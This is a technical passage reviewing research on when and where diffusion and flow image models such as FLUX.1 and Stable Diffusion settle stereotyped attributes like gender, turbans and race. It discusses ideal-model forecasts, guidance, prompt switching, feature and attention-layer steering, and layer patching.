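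Dehdashtian and colleagues also averaged SPI over 100 images of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3. The model added much of the turban in the early steps. SPI varied little between images at the first step, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a stereotypical predisposition. It varied somewhat more over the next few steps, and they take this to mean that the model tends to correct the stereotypes it has just added.

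They also looked at what the model would draw if it stopped after one prediction. From the latent zₜ, this forecast of the finished image is

x̂₀ = zₜ + t u = zₜ − t v

In three runs for "Iranian person", the forecast from the first step seemed to show someone with a turban and a beard, even when the finished picture had neither. Early forecasts from FLUX.1 also showed bright clothing, such as an orange veil, for Indians and a faded sombrero for Mexicans. The researchers conclude that the model associates these attributes with the nationalities themselves.

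### What a perfect model would forecast

The training objective implies that even a perfectly trained flow model would behave in much the same way, so the early turban isn't necessarily a sign of a hidden stereotype that the model later removes.

Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted velocity and ε − x₀. For any random quantity Y and any guess a,

E‖a − Y‖² = ‖a − E[Y]‖² + E‖Y − E[Y]‖²

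The last term doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess is the average of Y. The ideal velocity is therefore the average of ε − x₀ over all the training images and noise that could have produced the current latent:

v*(z, t, c) = E[ε − x₀ | zₜ = z, c]

At t = 1, the latent is the noise ε itself, so the average over images is simply the average for the caption, μ_c = E[x₀ | c], which gives

v* = ε − μ_c

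x̂₀ = ε − (ε − μ_c) = μ_c

The noise cancels, so the first forecast is the same for every seed. It is the average latent of all the training images that fit the prompt. If a share p of those images show a turban, then

μ_c = p μ_turban + (1 − p) μ_no turban

and a turban appears in the forecast with strength p, including in runs that will end without one. (The decoder isn't linear, so the decoded forecast only approximates the average picture.) Even a model trained on a representative set of photographs of Iranians, about a third of them with beards, would start with a faint beard.

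Dehdashtian and colleagues chose the early steps because the velocity at those steps points toward the mean of the data, citing *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024). "Predisposition" is a fair word for the result if it means that the learned distribution is skewed. But the forecast isn't evidence of a stereotype beyond that skew.

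The low variation between seeds is also expected. At the first step of an ideal model, u = μ_c − ε and δ is the same for every seed, so SPI varies only through the chance overlap between the noise and δ. In a latent of 65,536 numbers, the size FLUX.1 uses for a 512 × 512 image, this overlap changes the cosine by only about 1/√65,536 ≈ 0.004. The variation would be this small for any attribute, stereotype or not.

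### From one forecast to different pictures

After the first step, the forecasts for different seeds begin to diverge. Let q be the probability of a turban given the current latent and the prompt. In an ideal model, the average of q over all seeds equals p at every step. If 69 of 100 finished images show a turban, q starts at 69% in all 100 runs, then rises to 100% in 69 of them and falls to 0% in 31. Anyone who looked only at those 31 runs would think the model was correcting a stereotype, even though q rose in the other 69.

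A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a turban changes n of the latent's numbers from −1 to +1 and nothing else differs between the images. In a run that ends without a turban, and in which the noise in those numbers happens to balance out, Bayes' rule gives

log[q/(1 − q)] = log[p/(1 − p)] − 2n(1 − t)²/t²

The table gives q in percent for p = 69%.

| Time t | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
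|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

An attribute that changes much of the latent disappears from the forecast almost immediately, while a small one can remain until halfway through the run. How early an attribute appears therefore depends partly on its size. A large turban should settle earlier than a small mark on the forehead, even if the model associates both equally strongly with the prompt.

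*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves a more general result for data that form well-behaved clusters. Particular features emerge during narrow intervals of the generation process, and the timing depends on how far apart the clusters are and how much they vary internally. Preliminary experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that these intervals could help diagnose unfairness.

### Guidance exaggerates the first forecast

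With guidance, the first forecast is no longer the average for the prompt. Putting the two ideal predictions into Ho and Salimans's formula gives

x̂₀ = μ_c + w(μ_c − μ)

where μ is the average of all training images, whatever their captions. With the earlier figures for beards (60% of a nationality's images and 20% of all images), the beard's strength in the forecast rises from 60% to 100% at w = 1 and to 180% at w = 3. The second figure is impossible as a share of images. It means that the latent is heading for something more beard-like than the average bearded training image. The forecast is still the same for every seed, so guidance can make an early stereotype stronger without making it more varied.

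This may explain why a turban is so easy to see in the early forecasts for Iranians even though only 38% of FLUX.1's finished images have one. Stable Diffusion 3 would be better for testing this than FLUX.1-dev, because FLUX.1-dev has guidance built in.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show that guidance in the noisiest steps can make the finished images less varied. In a one-dimensional example with perfect denoisers, one of the two groups in the data almost vanished from the output when they applied guidance at every step. The group came back when they switched guidance off in the noisiest steps. In large image models, early guidance led the results toward a handful of "template images" per prompt. Limiting guidance to a middle interval made the images from Stable Diffusion XL more varied. On a standard set of photographs, the best result used guidance in only 6 of 32 steps and lowered the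 error score from 1.81 to 1.40.

They didn't count stereotypes, but turning guidance off in the first few steps would also be easy to try on "a photo of an Iranian person". If turbans became much rarer, early guidance would be responsible for part of the excess of turbans.

### What SPI adds to a count

In an ideal model without guidance, the first forecast equals the average of the finished latents. Counting turbans in the finished images therefore shows everything that a turban that appears early would show about the model's overall tendency, and does so more precisely. Unlike SPI, the stereotype score also compares that count with reality.

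The forecast needs only a single pass through the network instead of hundreds of finished images. A researcher could also use it as a check by comparing it with the average of the finished latents from many seeds. If the turban were much stronger in the forecast, guidance, errors in the network or the sampling procedure must have weakened it along the way.

SPI can also suggest when to intervene, but it can't show whether an intervention at that time would work.

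### Changing the prompt partway through

A more direct test is to change the prompt during generation. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of how models depict people when the prompt states their gender. Given the same seed and occupation, the models tended to draw men doing the job and women posing for the camera.

The researchers gave the model one gender for the first steps and the other gender for the rest. They measured how much of the first gender's layout remained and how often the finished picture showed the second gender.

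| Model | Steps with the first gender | First gender's layout kept | Pictures showing the second gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 81% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 of 28 | 77% | 81% |
| FLUX.1 | 6 of 28 | 81% | 50% |
| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 57% | 100% |

In FLUX.1, naming one gender in the prompt for about the first fifth of the steps was enough to fix the person's gender in half of the pictures, even though the prompt named the other gender for the remaining steps. This is much stronger evidence that early steps matter than a high SPI is, because the experiment changes the early prompt and observes the result.

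PixArt-Σ, another diffusion transformer, seems to settle gender later, but the paper's results for it are inconsistent. In a separate comparison, the early steps followed one fixed gender, and only 79.8% of the finished pictures showed the requested gender. If the later steps always determined gender, that figure should be close to 100%.

Another comparison started with a neutral prompt, such as "a person working as a chef", and named the gender only later in generation. The finished pictures showed the requested gender in 89–91% of cases, 9 to 11 percentage points less than when the prompt named it from the start. So in some runs, the neutral prompt had already set a gender that adding "woman" or "man" later couldn't change.

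Chakraborty and colleagues also tried having the model follow the average of its "man" and "woman" predictions in the early steps, then its prediction for the requested gender. At the first step of an ideal model, this replaces a skewed average with an even mix of the two genders. Some differences in posture, activity and objects between pictures of men and women appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. The method reduced these differences by 58–72%, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

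Sharing the early steps had less effect on other attributes. The difference in perceived age fell by 29–40%, and an overall measure of differences in expression, clothing and accessories fell by 13–28%. Women's jewelry became slightly more common relative to men's. Part of a stereotype can therefore enter the image after the pose and composition have formed.

None of these experiments involved nationality, but the same design would work for turbans. A researcher could use "a photo of an Iranian person" for the first few steps and "a photo of a person" for the rest, then reverse the order and count the turbans in both sets of images.

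### Steering the text vectors during generation

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) leaves the prompt unchanged and adjusts its text vectors while Stable Diffusion 2.1 is running. At selected steps, the method decodes the model's forecast of the final image, uses CLIP to compare it with a target such as "a female person", and changes the vectors to bring the next forecast closer to the target.

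They compared updates made 10–50%, 30–70% and 50–90% of the way through the denoising steps. In the examples they show, early updates changed the person more coherently, while late ones mostly affected local details. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing, because the changed vectors remain in use until the end, so an early update also affects the late steps. Restoring the original vectors after each window would make the test fairer.

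The researchers also tested a small correction after about 5% of the steps. They measured gender imbalance on a scale where lower is better.

| Updates to the text vectors | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Initial correction only | 0.81 |
| Repeated updates from 10% to 50% | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.25 |

The initial correction alone did almost nothing. It consisted of only a few small updates, based on a forecast that was still very blurry. CLIP judges such forecasts poorly, which is why Kim and colleagues skip the first 10% of steps in the main procedure. The result shows that this particular correction was too weak or inaccurate, and it is still consistent with gender settling early.

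### Changing the latent itself

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, intervened on the latent instead of the text. They treated each channel of the latent as a matrix X and split it into simpler patterns:

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U and V describe the patterns, and the singular values in S give their strengths. The researchers changed one singular value at a chosen step, let Stable Diffusion 2.1 finish the image, and looked at what was different.

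Changes at 0.9T to 0.7T, where T is pure noise, affected broad attributes such as gender, pose, age and background. Changes closer to the finished image affected finer ones, such as glasses, colors and the texture of a belt. (The paper calls the noisy steps "later" because it counts time from the clean image, but they come first in generation.)

This matches the order in the table for the ideal model. It is weaker evidence of how often each attribute changes, because the researchers show selected examples and don't count the changes. The same kind of edit could alter gender and wrinkles in one picture but not in another. In a separate model trained on celebrity faces, gender and age changed at around 0.6T to 0.5T, so the exact timing doesn't carry over between models.

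Roos and colleagues found a similar window in their model of colored digits by adding fresh noise at different times. On a noise scale that ran from 80 down to 0, the added noise had almost no effect on how often a digit had its usual background color, except between levels 40 and 5. They suggest that the color is determined between these two levels. In the runs they inspected, the final color became predictable at a level of about 15, when the image was still very noisy. They caution that this might be specific to colored backgrounds.

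### Visible, predictable and fixed

*LightFair* seems to contradict these results. In its example of a doctor, gender was almost indistinguishable at 0.7T, and hair and facial features appeared only gradually after that. The researchers conclude that the main concept forms early and attributes such as gender form late. But they agree with the other studies that denoising recovers broad shapes before fine detail.

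Much of the disagreement may come from what each study looked at. Chakraborty and colleagues decoded the forecasts rather than the noisy latents, and a forecast can show a woman while the noisy picture still shows only a vague figure. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the requested gender was recognizable in 90% of the forecasts after about 26% of the steps, which is close to 0.7T. The prompts in that test named the gender, so the timing for a plain "doctor" could be different.

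The gender of a person in the image can still change after it becomes recognizable. When the researchers switched the gender word after 40% of the steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0, well after the first gender had become recognizable, the finished picture showed the new gender 71% of the time. In FLUX.1, gender was recognizable after 11% of the steps, and switching the word after 21% produced the new gender only half the time. An intervention that comes too late for FLUX.1 could therefore still work in an older model such as Stable Diffusion 2.0.

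## Features and attention layers that settle what the prompt leaves open

Switching the prompt partway through generation shows when the model settles a person's gender, but not which part of the image network does so. To find that part, researchers have examined the features, attention maps and individual layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

### DiffLens: turning features up

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffLens, a method for finding and adjusting the features that control an attribute. They tried it on Stable Diffusion and on P2, a model that draws celebrity faces without a prompt. In both, they worked on the middle block of the U-Net, where the image representation is smallest.

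DiffLens begins with a sparse autoencoder, which turns the block's activation vector h into feature values s and back:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec s + b

TopK keeps the 32 largest values in the list and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no separate penalty for using many features. The list has 5,120 entries for Stable Diffusion, and the same autoencoder is used at every denoising step.

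The researchers then rank the features. They train a small linear classifier to read an attribute such as "male" from the block's activations. If F(s) is the probability the classifier gives, the score of feature i in one image is

Sᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

where s′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral measures how strongly the classifier's answer responds to the feature as all the features rise from the baseline to their actual values. DiffLens adds up the scores over all steps and 1,000 images per attribute, and keeps the top 30 features.

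With two classes and a baseline of zero, a linear classifier makes this score proportional to sᵢ(w·dᵢ). Here dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to h, and w is the direction the classifier associates with "male". An invented example shows the effect:

| Feature | Activity | Match with "male" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mustache | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain background | 10 | 0 | 0 |

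A ranking by activity alone would put the background first. But the score still describes only what the classifier responds to, and the image network might not use the same features. The last stage tests this by multiplying the chosen features A by a number β while the model draws:

h ← h + Σ_{i∈A} (β − 1) sᵢ dᵢ

With β = 1.5, the block receives each chosen feature at 1.5 times its original strength. The part of h that the autoencoder failed to capture stays unchanged.

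### What scaling does to the pictures

Shi and colleagues measure imbalance as the distance between the shares in the generated pictures and equal shares. For two genders, this distance is √2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of one gender, so it converts easily into percentages. The table gives approximate results for P2. The error score compares the pictures with real photographs, and lower is better.

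| What the researchers changed | Share of the more common gender | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 33.4 |
| The most active neurons | 63% | 34.3 |
| The most active features | 71% | 32.7 |
| The highest-scoring neurons | 55% | 41.7 |
| The highest-scoring features | 50% | 31.9 |

The ranking accounts for most of the improvement in balance, and the autoencoder mainly keeps the pictures intact. The third row serves as a control. Scaling features that were merely active made the imbalance worse, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance. The experiment with gender features in the text encoder failed a similar check.

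The researchers tested DiffLens in Stable Diffusion on doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The more common gender's average share fell from about 90% to 53%. DiffLens did less well on race, where the distance from equal shares fell only from 0.558 to 0.401, while two competing methods got below 0.2. The race figures are also less reliable because they come from the classifier FairFace. *Probing intrinsic bias* (2026) reports that FairFace failed to detect 69% of the Native American faces that SDXL generated.

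The researchers found that several individual features contributed to perceived gender, including one for short hair and one for mustaches. A "side pose" feature was linked to both gender and age, apparently because the pose often appears in pictures of older men. So what a classifier labels "male" can be a combination of smaller attributes that the researchers can strengthen separately.

### Control without an explanation of the default

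These experiments are good evidence that the features can set a person's gender, but weaker evidence about why the model draws nurses as women when nobody changes the features. For Stable Diffusion, DiffLens picks a gender at random for each batch of images, with equal probability, and turns up the features for that gender. The even split therefore comes from a random choice made outside the model. Turning up the features produces the chosen gender, but those features might not be what skewed the original images toward one gender.

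However, multiplication leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it can work only if some of the features for the rarer gender are already active in the original runs. That would fit the early forecasts described above, which mix the possible outcomes before one of them dominates.

The search in Stable Diffusion also relied on prompts that name the attribute. The autoencoder was trained on 100,000 images with prompts such as "A face photo of a male doctor", and the classifier on prompts such as "a male old Indian person". The features may therefore represent how the model responds to the word "male", which is not necessarily how it comes to generate a man when the prompt mentions only "doctor". P2 avoids this problem because it takes no prompt, but that also means it is given no concept, such as "doctor", to stereotype.

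### BiasMap: two words on the same part of the picture

In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) studied the U-Net's cross-attention layers. They generated 100 images for each of 20 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". They then examined which parts of each image respond to "nurse" and which to "gender".

Adding up the attention to a word over all blocks, steps and attention heads gives a heat map for that word. The word "gender" isn't in the original prompt, so its heat map is made with a borrowed technique for mapping words outside the prompt. A second prompt, "A photo of the face of a nurse and gender", supplies the keys for the attention calculation, while the queries still come from the picture being generated. This calculation doesn't affect the picture.

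They keep the strongest 30% of each map as a region and calculate the overlap between the regions M_a and M_b:

IoU = |M_a ∩ M_b| / |M_a ∪ M_b|

The result is 0 for regions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.363 for "gender" and the profession, and 0.414 for "race" and the profession, so the two regions had between half and three fifths of their area in common. Chakraborty and colleagues call this entanglement and treat it as a hidden bias that counting men and women would not reveal.

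The observed overlaps are well above the value expected for two regions placed at random, about 0.09/0.51 = 0.18, but regions in a portrait are not placed at random. The prompt is for the face of a nurse, and the nurse's gender is visible in that face, so even a model with no stereotypes should direct both words to it. A word such as "age" or "nose" would probably overlap with "nurse" too.

The bare word "gender" also can't show the direction of an association. A high overlap would look the same whether the model connects nurses with women, with men or with neither.

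If overlap measured a stereotype, it should at least tend to be higher for professions with a larger gender imbalance. Some of the published results for the unmodified model are:

| Profession | Overlap with "gender" | Share of the more common gender |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 0.487 | 66% |
| Journalist | 0.434 | 51% |
| Nurse | 0.404 | 100% |
| Waiter | 0.370 | 100% |
| Driver | 0.214 | 84% |
| Mechanic | 0.175 | 94% |

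Across all 20 professions, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.3. With so few professions this could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected positive relationship. "Mechanic" may score low because the word draws attention to overalls and tools, which lie outside the face.

The researchers' own check of the measure is not reassuring either. They compared the map for "race" with maps for eight other words and found more overlap for words with closer meanings, from 0.25 for "language" to 0.40 for "ethnicity". They take this as proof that overlap captures meaning. But in the main experiment, "race" overlapped more with "firefighter" (0.566) than it did with its near-synonym "ethnicity" in this check.

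### Reducing the overlap

BiasMap also intervenes at each denoising step, nudging the latent in the direction that most reduces a smooth version of the overlap. This lowered the average overlap with "gender" from 0.363 to 0.215, but the more common gender's share fell only from about 80% to 74%. Fair Diffusion, which adds instructions about gender, lowered that share to 57%, while the overlap rose to 0.393.

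Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model's representation can be biased even when its pictures are balanced. The same numbers also fit the simpler explanation that overlap and bias are different things. The intervention reduced imbalance more for race, from 0.82 to 0.38 on a scale where zero is balanced. A control that disturbed the latent by the same amount without reducing the overlap would show whether the reduced overlap caused the drop.

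The maps for separate blocks are another reason to be cautious about locating bias this way, because low overlap with "gender" in the middle of the U-Net doesn't mean that the middle has little to do with gender. Overlap was highest in the most detailed blocks at the two ends, at 0.48 and 0.47 for firefighters. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, roughly chance level, in a coarse block near the middle. The researchers infer that associations form mainly at the two ends, but DiffLens can change a person's gender from the middle block.

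### When the prompt is silent

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, object to methods that search for an attribute by naming it in a prompt. A common one is *prompt injection*, a form of activation patching. The researcher gives one cross-attention layer a prompt such as "a photo of a woman", gives all the other layers a neutral prompt, and checks whether the picture changes. In one example from the diffusion transformer SANA, doing this at a single layer changed the pictured doctor from a man to a woman.

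This shows where an explicit word can take effect, but it can only select a cross-attention layer, because the other layers don't receive text. When the prompt doesn't mention gender, cross-attention has no word such as "woman" to pass on, but the model still has to draw someone. Its defaults can be strong even for the plainest prompts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), 94% of the people that GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a person" had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-type scale.

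Zaleska and colleagues propose that the starting noise contains scattered hints, such as longer hair in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person. To look for the layers involved, they let Stable Diffusion 1.5 make its own choices:

1. They generate images from prompts such as "a headshot of a person" and save the activations of every attention layer at every step, averaged over the picture.
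2. CLIP labels the finished images, for example as men or women.
3. For each layer and step, they train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations, then rank the layers by the probes' accuracy.

Probes on self-attention layers were generally more accurate than those on cross-attention layers, and accuracy peaked around the middle of the network. For gender, the researchers selected the self-attention layer in the middle block and three layers in the stage after it. Every set they selected for age and race also includes the middle-block layer. Their search largely supports using the middle block, though they criticize earlier work, including DiffLens, for choosing it by convention.

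The model drew so few old people that the researchers added hints about age, such as "a person with gray hair", to some prompts.

### Steering the selected layers

An accurate probe is only an observation, so the researchers also used the probes to intervene. Each probe has a weight vector ŵ that points from one class toward the other. They add this direction to the layer's activations H:

H′ = H + α ŵ/‖ŵ‖

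The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering starts after the first 15 steps, because the probes are less accurate before that. A single direction taken from five steps worked nearly as well as a separate one for each step, so the direction that represents gender seems to change little once it has formed.

The table compares steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks, using the same four occupations as DiffLens. Each number is the distance from equal shares.

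| | Unmodified | Cross-attention | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

The more common gender's share fell from 90% to 76% with cross-attention and to 56% with self-attention. The probes were trained on pictures of "a person", so a direction found without specifying an occupation also applies to nurses and firefighters.

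The difference between the two kinds of layer is large, but it could partly reflect the method. The same α has a stronger effect on a layer with small activations, so a fair comparison has to scale α to each layer. Self-attention also lost part of its advantage when the researchers fine-tuned the layers instead of steering them. Fine-tuning self-attention worked better for gender (0.463 versus 0.535) but worse for age (0.770 versus 0.681) and race (0.524 versus 0.449).

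They tested the choice of layers on SDXL with the prompt "a photo of the USA president", steering 100 images toward Barack Obama.

| Layers steered | Success | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Selecting layers helps, but steering random layers still succeeded half the time, which suggests that many layers carry some of the information. The comparison is also circular, because the steering direction comes from the probe, so a layer with a poor probe gets a poor direction. A random layer might fail because it has little influence on who appears, or because its probe gave the wrong direction.

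The conference abstract of *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* calls the selected layers "causally responsible for making the decisions". The longer version says only that they have the highest "attribute separability", which is closer to what the experiments show.

Localization can also work better for some attributes than for others. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) found that gender bias in CLIP's image encoder was concentrated in a few attention heads in the last layers, while age bias was more diffuse. It used a stricter control, comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers.

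On FLUX, steering ten selected layers toward women raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. FLUX uses joint attention, so the contrast between self-attention and cross-attention doesn't apply. The layers of diffusion transformers still differ greatly in importance, and Chen and colleagues call the most influential ones "semantic binding hubs".

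### Is an unstated choice a different mechanism?

Zaleska and colleagues tested their starting assumption by comparing runs in which "a photo of a person" happened to produce a man with runs in which the prompt was "a photo of a man". A probe distinguished the two with 62% accuracy on new examples, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 71% for women and 89% for younger people. The researchers conclude that the model's defaults and its response to explicit requests depend on distinct mechanisms.

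Different activations for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a man" don't show that different mechanisms produced the man. The two prompts feed different text vectors into every cross-attention layer, so the activations would differ even if the mechanism were the same. "A photo of a man" may also produce more conventionally masculine pictures than "a photo of a person" does.

Another comparison in the paper is evidence against two separate mechanisms. The researchers took steering directions from neutral prompts and from prompts that name the gender, and used both in the same layers. The distance from equal shares was almost the same, at 0.089 with the neutral prompts and 0.087 with the explicit ones. If the mechanisms were separate, a direction learned from one should not control the other so well. The neutral version did have the practical advantage of keeping the pictures closer to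 the originals (a similarity of 0.883 versus 0.850). However, the paper's main result for gender matches the explicit version on all four published scores, so it may have come from prompts that state the gender.

This partly answers the objection to DiffLens. Naming the attribute in the prompt could still hide something, but for gender in Stable Diffusion, it seems to identify much the same parts of the model as leaving the attribute unnamed.

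### The seed picks the person, but the prompt affects the odds

A more basic limitation of the neutral-prompt method is that it can't show what determines how likely a model is to produce each gender. Its prompts for gender never state the gender, so the noise determines whether a given run produces a man or a woman. The probes only find layers that represent that result.

Suppose that 100 runs of the prompt "a photo of a nurse" produce 95 women and five men. The seed determines which runs show men, and self-attention may well spread that outcome through the picture. A study of stereotypes needs to explain why the split is 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50, but comparing these runs with each other can't reveal the cause, because it is present in all of them.

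Zaleska and colleagues write that cross-attention "remains agnostic" when the prompt doesn't specify the attribute. That may be roughly true of "person", but other words can favor a gender without naming it. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2026) added accessories, such as "wearing a pink hat", to Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts that never mentioned gender. The added text changed the average gender imbalance (where zero is an even split) from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses, from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics, and from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants. A scarf made the imbalance among assistants much larger, and a briefcase reduced it among secretaries.

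They also tried to find out which words were responsible. For "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", they removed the part of a word's text vector c that points in the direction of s, the vector for "woman":

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩/⟨s, s⟩) s

Changing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Changing either whole phrase, "an assistant" or "a pink hat", gave the person male characteristics. Changing both phrases at once produced a picture of a hat with no person.

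Li and colleagues suggest that information about a noun leaks into neighboring words. This can't fully explain the result for "an assistant", at least within the text encoder, because CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right and its vector for "an" contains nothing about the word that follows. Changing more vectors may just disturb the prompt more, as the missing person suggests. The evidence is only a handful of published pictures, but if the result holds up, editing one word's vector may not be enough to remove an association.

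### What each method needs to know in advance

None of the three main methods discovers an attribute from scratch.

| | What the researcher must name | Does the prompt that makes the images name it? | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLens | Classes such as "male" and "old" | Yes in Stable Diffusion; P2 has no prompt | Scaling the features changes gender and age strongly, race less |
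| BiasMap | The two words to map | No | Less overlap, but only slightly less gender imbalance |
| Neutral-prompt probes | Classes for CLIP to label | Usually not | Steering the selected layers works better than steering random ones |

DiffLens comes closest to discovering attributes, because a search for "male" turned up mustaches and poses that nobody had listed. A researcher could go further by dropping the classifier. In the turban example, they would train the autoencoder on neutral prompts, compare each feature's average activity for "a photo of an Iranian person" and "a photo of a person", and look at the pictures that activate the features with the largest differences.

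The researcher could next set those features to zero (β = 0) and count the turbans again with the same seeds. Unlike turning the features up, this would test whether they are necessary for the model's default. As a control, the researcher could remove equally active features that don't differ between the two prompts. If the turbans disappeared only when the original features were removed, the researcher would have found features the default depends on, but not what activates them. Giving the U-Net the vectors for "person" at one cross-attention layer at a time, and those for "Iranian" at all the others, could show which layers' text input keeps the features active.

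## Which layers carry the stereotype in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 consist of a long stack of similar blocks, or layers, in which text and image tokens mix throughout. They lack the middle block and cross-attention layers, which are obvious places to look for stereotypes in a U-Net. Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find which layers in the stack matter for stereotypes, and based a steering method called FairFlow on the result.

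Other researchers had already traced attributes in U-Nets in a similar way. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to the vector of a key word in a Stable Diffusion prompt, such as an artist's name. They then restored one layer at a time from a run without the noise and used CLIP to check whether the picture matched the prompt again. Restoring any one of many U-Net layers could repair the picture, but the layers that worked for style were different from those that worked for action. In the text encoder, only restoring the first self-attention layer repaired it. They tested objects, styles, colors and actions, but not gender or nationality. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single layer with this effect in the text encoders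 of SDXL and DeepFloyd. They then gave a few neighboring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. In SDXL, changing the prompt for three of the 70 layers was enough to remove an artist's style.

### Copying one layer's output

Chen and colleagues run a model with the same seed on two prompts that name the same occupation but differ in one demographic word, such as "male" and "female". They then patch a single layer by copying its output from the target run into the source run.

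They copy only the image tokens, and only while t falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the noisiest part of generation. This window is consistent with the prompt-switching experiments, in which FLUX.1 often fixed a person's gender early in generation.

The score for layer l is

C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched image, target image)

where LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of an image-recognition network. A high score means that copying this one layer made the source picture look like the target. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of prompts for gender and race.

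Each layer of a transformer adds an update r to the running state h of the tokens:

h_{l+1} = h_l + r_l

The researchers say they copy the "residual output", which could mean the whole state or only the update. Their results fit the update better, because copying the whole state of the image tokens at the last layer would give the source run exactly the target's velocity, so the scores should be highest at the end of the network.

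In FLUX.1, the scores have sharp peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, counting from 0. The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 are less distinct, so the researchers chose the high-scoring layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call the selected layers "semantic binding hubs". FLUX.1 has 57 layers, so its four hubs make up 7% of the network. Stable Diffusion 3 has 24 layers, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), so its six hubs make up 25%.

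### A proposed division of labor

Chen and colleagues then examined attention in these layers with two main measures. The first is how evenly the image patches receive attention from one another. If P(i) is patch i's share of that attention and there are N patches, the measure is

G = −Σ P(i) log P(i) / log N

The first measure equals 1 if every patch receives the same attention and 0 if one patch receives all of it. The second measures how much the image tokens take from the word for the attribute, by multiplying their attention to that word by the length of its value vector.

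From these measures, the researchers propose three stages:

- **Early hubs** (layer 2 in FLUX.1, layers 0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3) spread attention over the whole picture and set up its rough structure.
- **Middle hubs** (layer 18 in FLUX.1, layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3) take the most from the attribute word and write it into the image.
- **Late hubs** (layer 54 in FLUX.1, layer 19 onward in Stable Diffusion 3) again spread attention widely and pass the attribute on to the rest of the picture.

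Layer 26 in FLUX.1 doesn't fit this scheme, because its attention is weak by both measures. The researchers suggest that later layers refine the attribute in their MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, but they didn't test this. The "middle" hub in Stable Diffusion 3 is also a poor fit, because it is only the fourth of 24 layers.

The second measure needs a comparison with other words. If "hat" or "photo" influences the image tokens at layer 18 as much as "female" does, then layer 18 is simply where the text has the most influence.

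### Layers that matter for any picture

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Flow*, measured the importance of each layer in order to edit images, not to study stereotypes. They generated pictures from 64 prompts about a wide range of objects, then skipped one layer at a time and compared the new pictures with the originals. In FLUX.1, skipping any one of ten layers had a large effect: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56.

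Three of the four hubs in FLUX.1 are on this list, and the fourth, layer 26, is next to a listed layer. Four layers picked at random would include at least three from the list only about 1.5% of the time. The three hubs also stayed on the list when the researchers tried three other measures of image similarity. In examples from Avrahami and colleagues, skipping layer 18 changed the picture's overall structure and its subject's identity.

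In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed blocks from FLUX.1 and tested prompts about color, shape and position. They too singled out block 18, and suggest that it may mark the boundary between the double-stream and single-stream blocks (counting from 0, it is the last double-stream block). They found that color, shape and position depended on the various blocks in similar ways. Block 18 may therefore affect gender because it affects most of what a prompt asks for.

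In Stable Diffusion 3, by contrast, the most important layers in the skipping test were 0, 7, 8 and 9. Only layer 0 is also a hub, and chance alone would produce one match on average.

| Model | Hub | Proposed role | Large effect on pictures of objects when skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 2 | Rough structure | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | 18 | Writing in the attribute | Yes |
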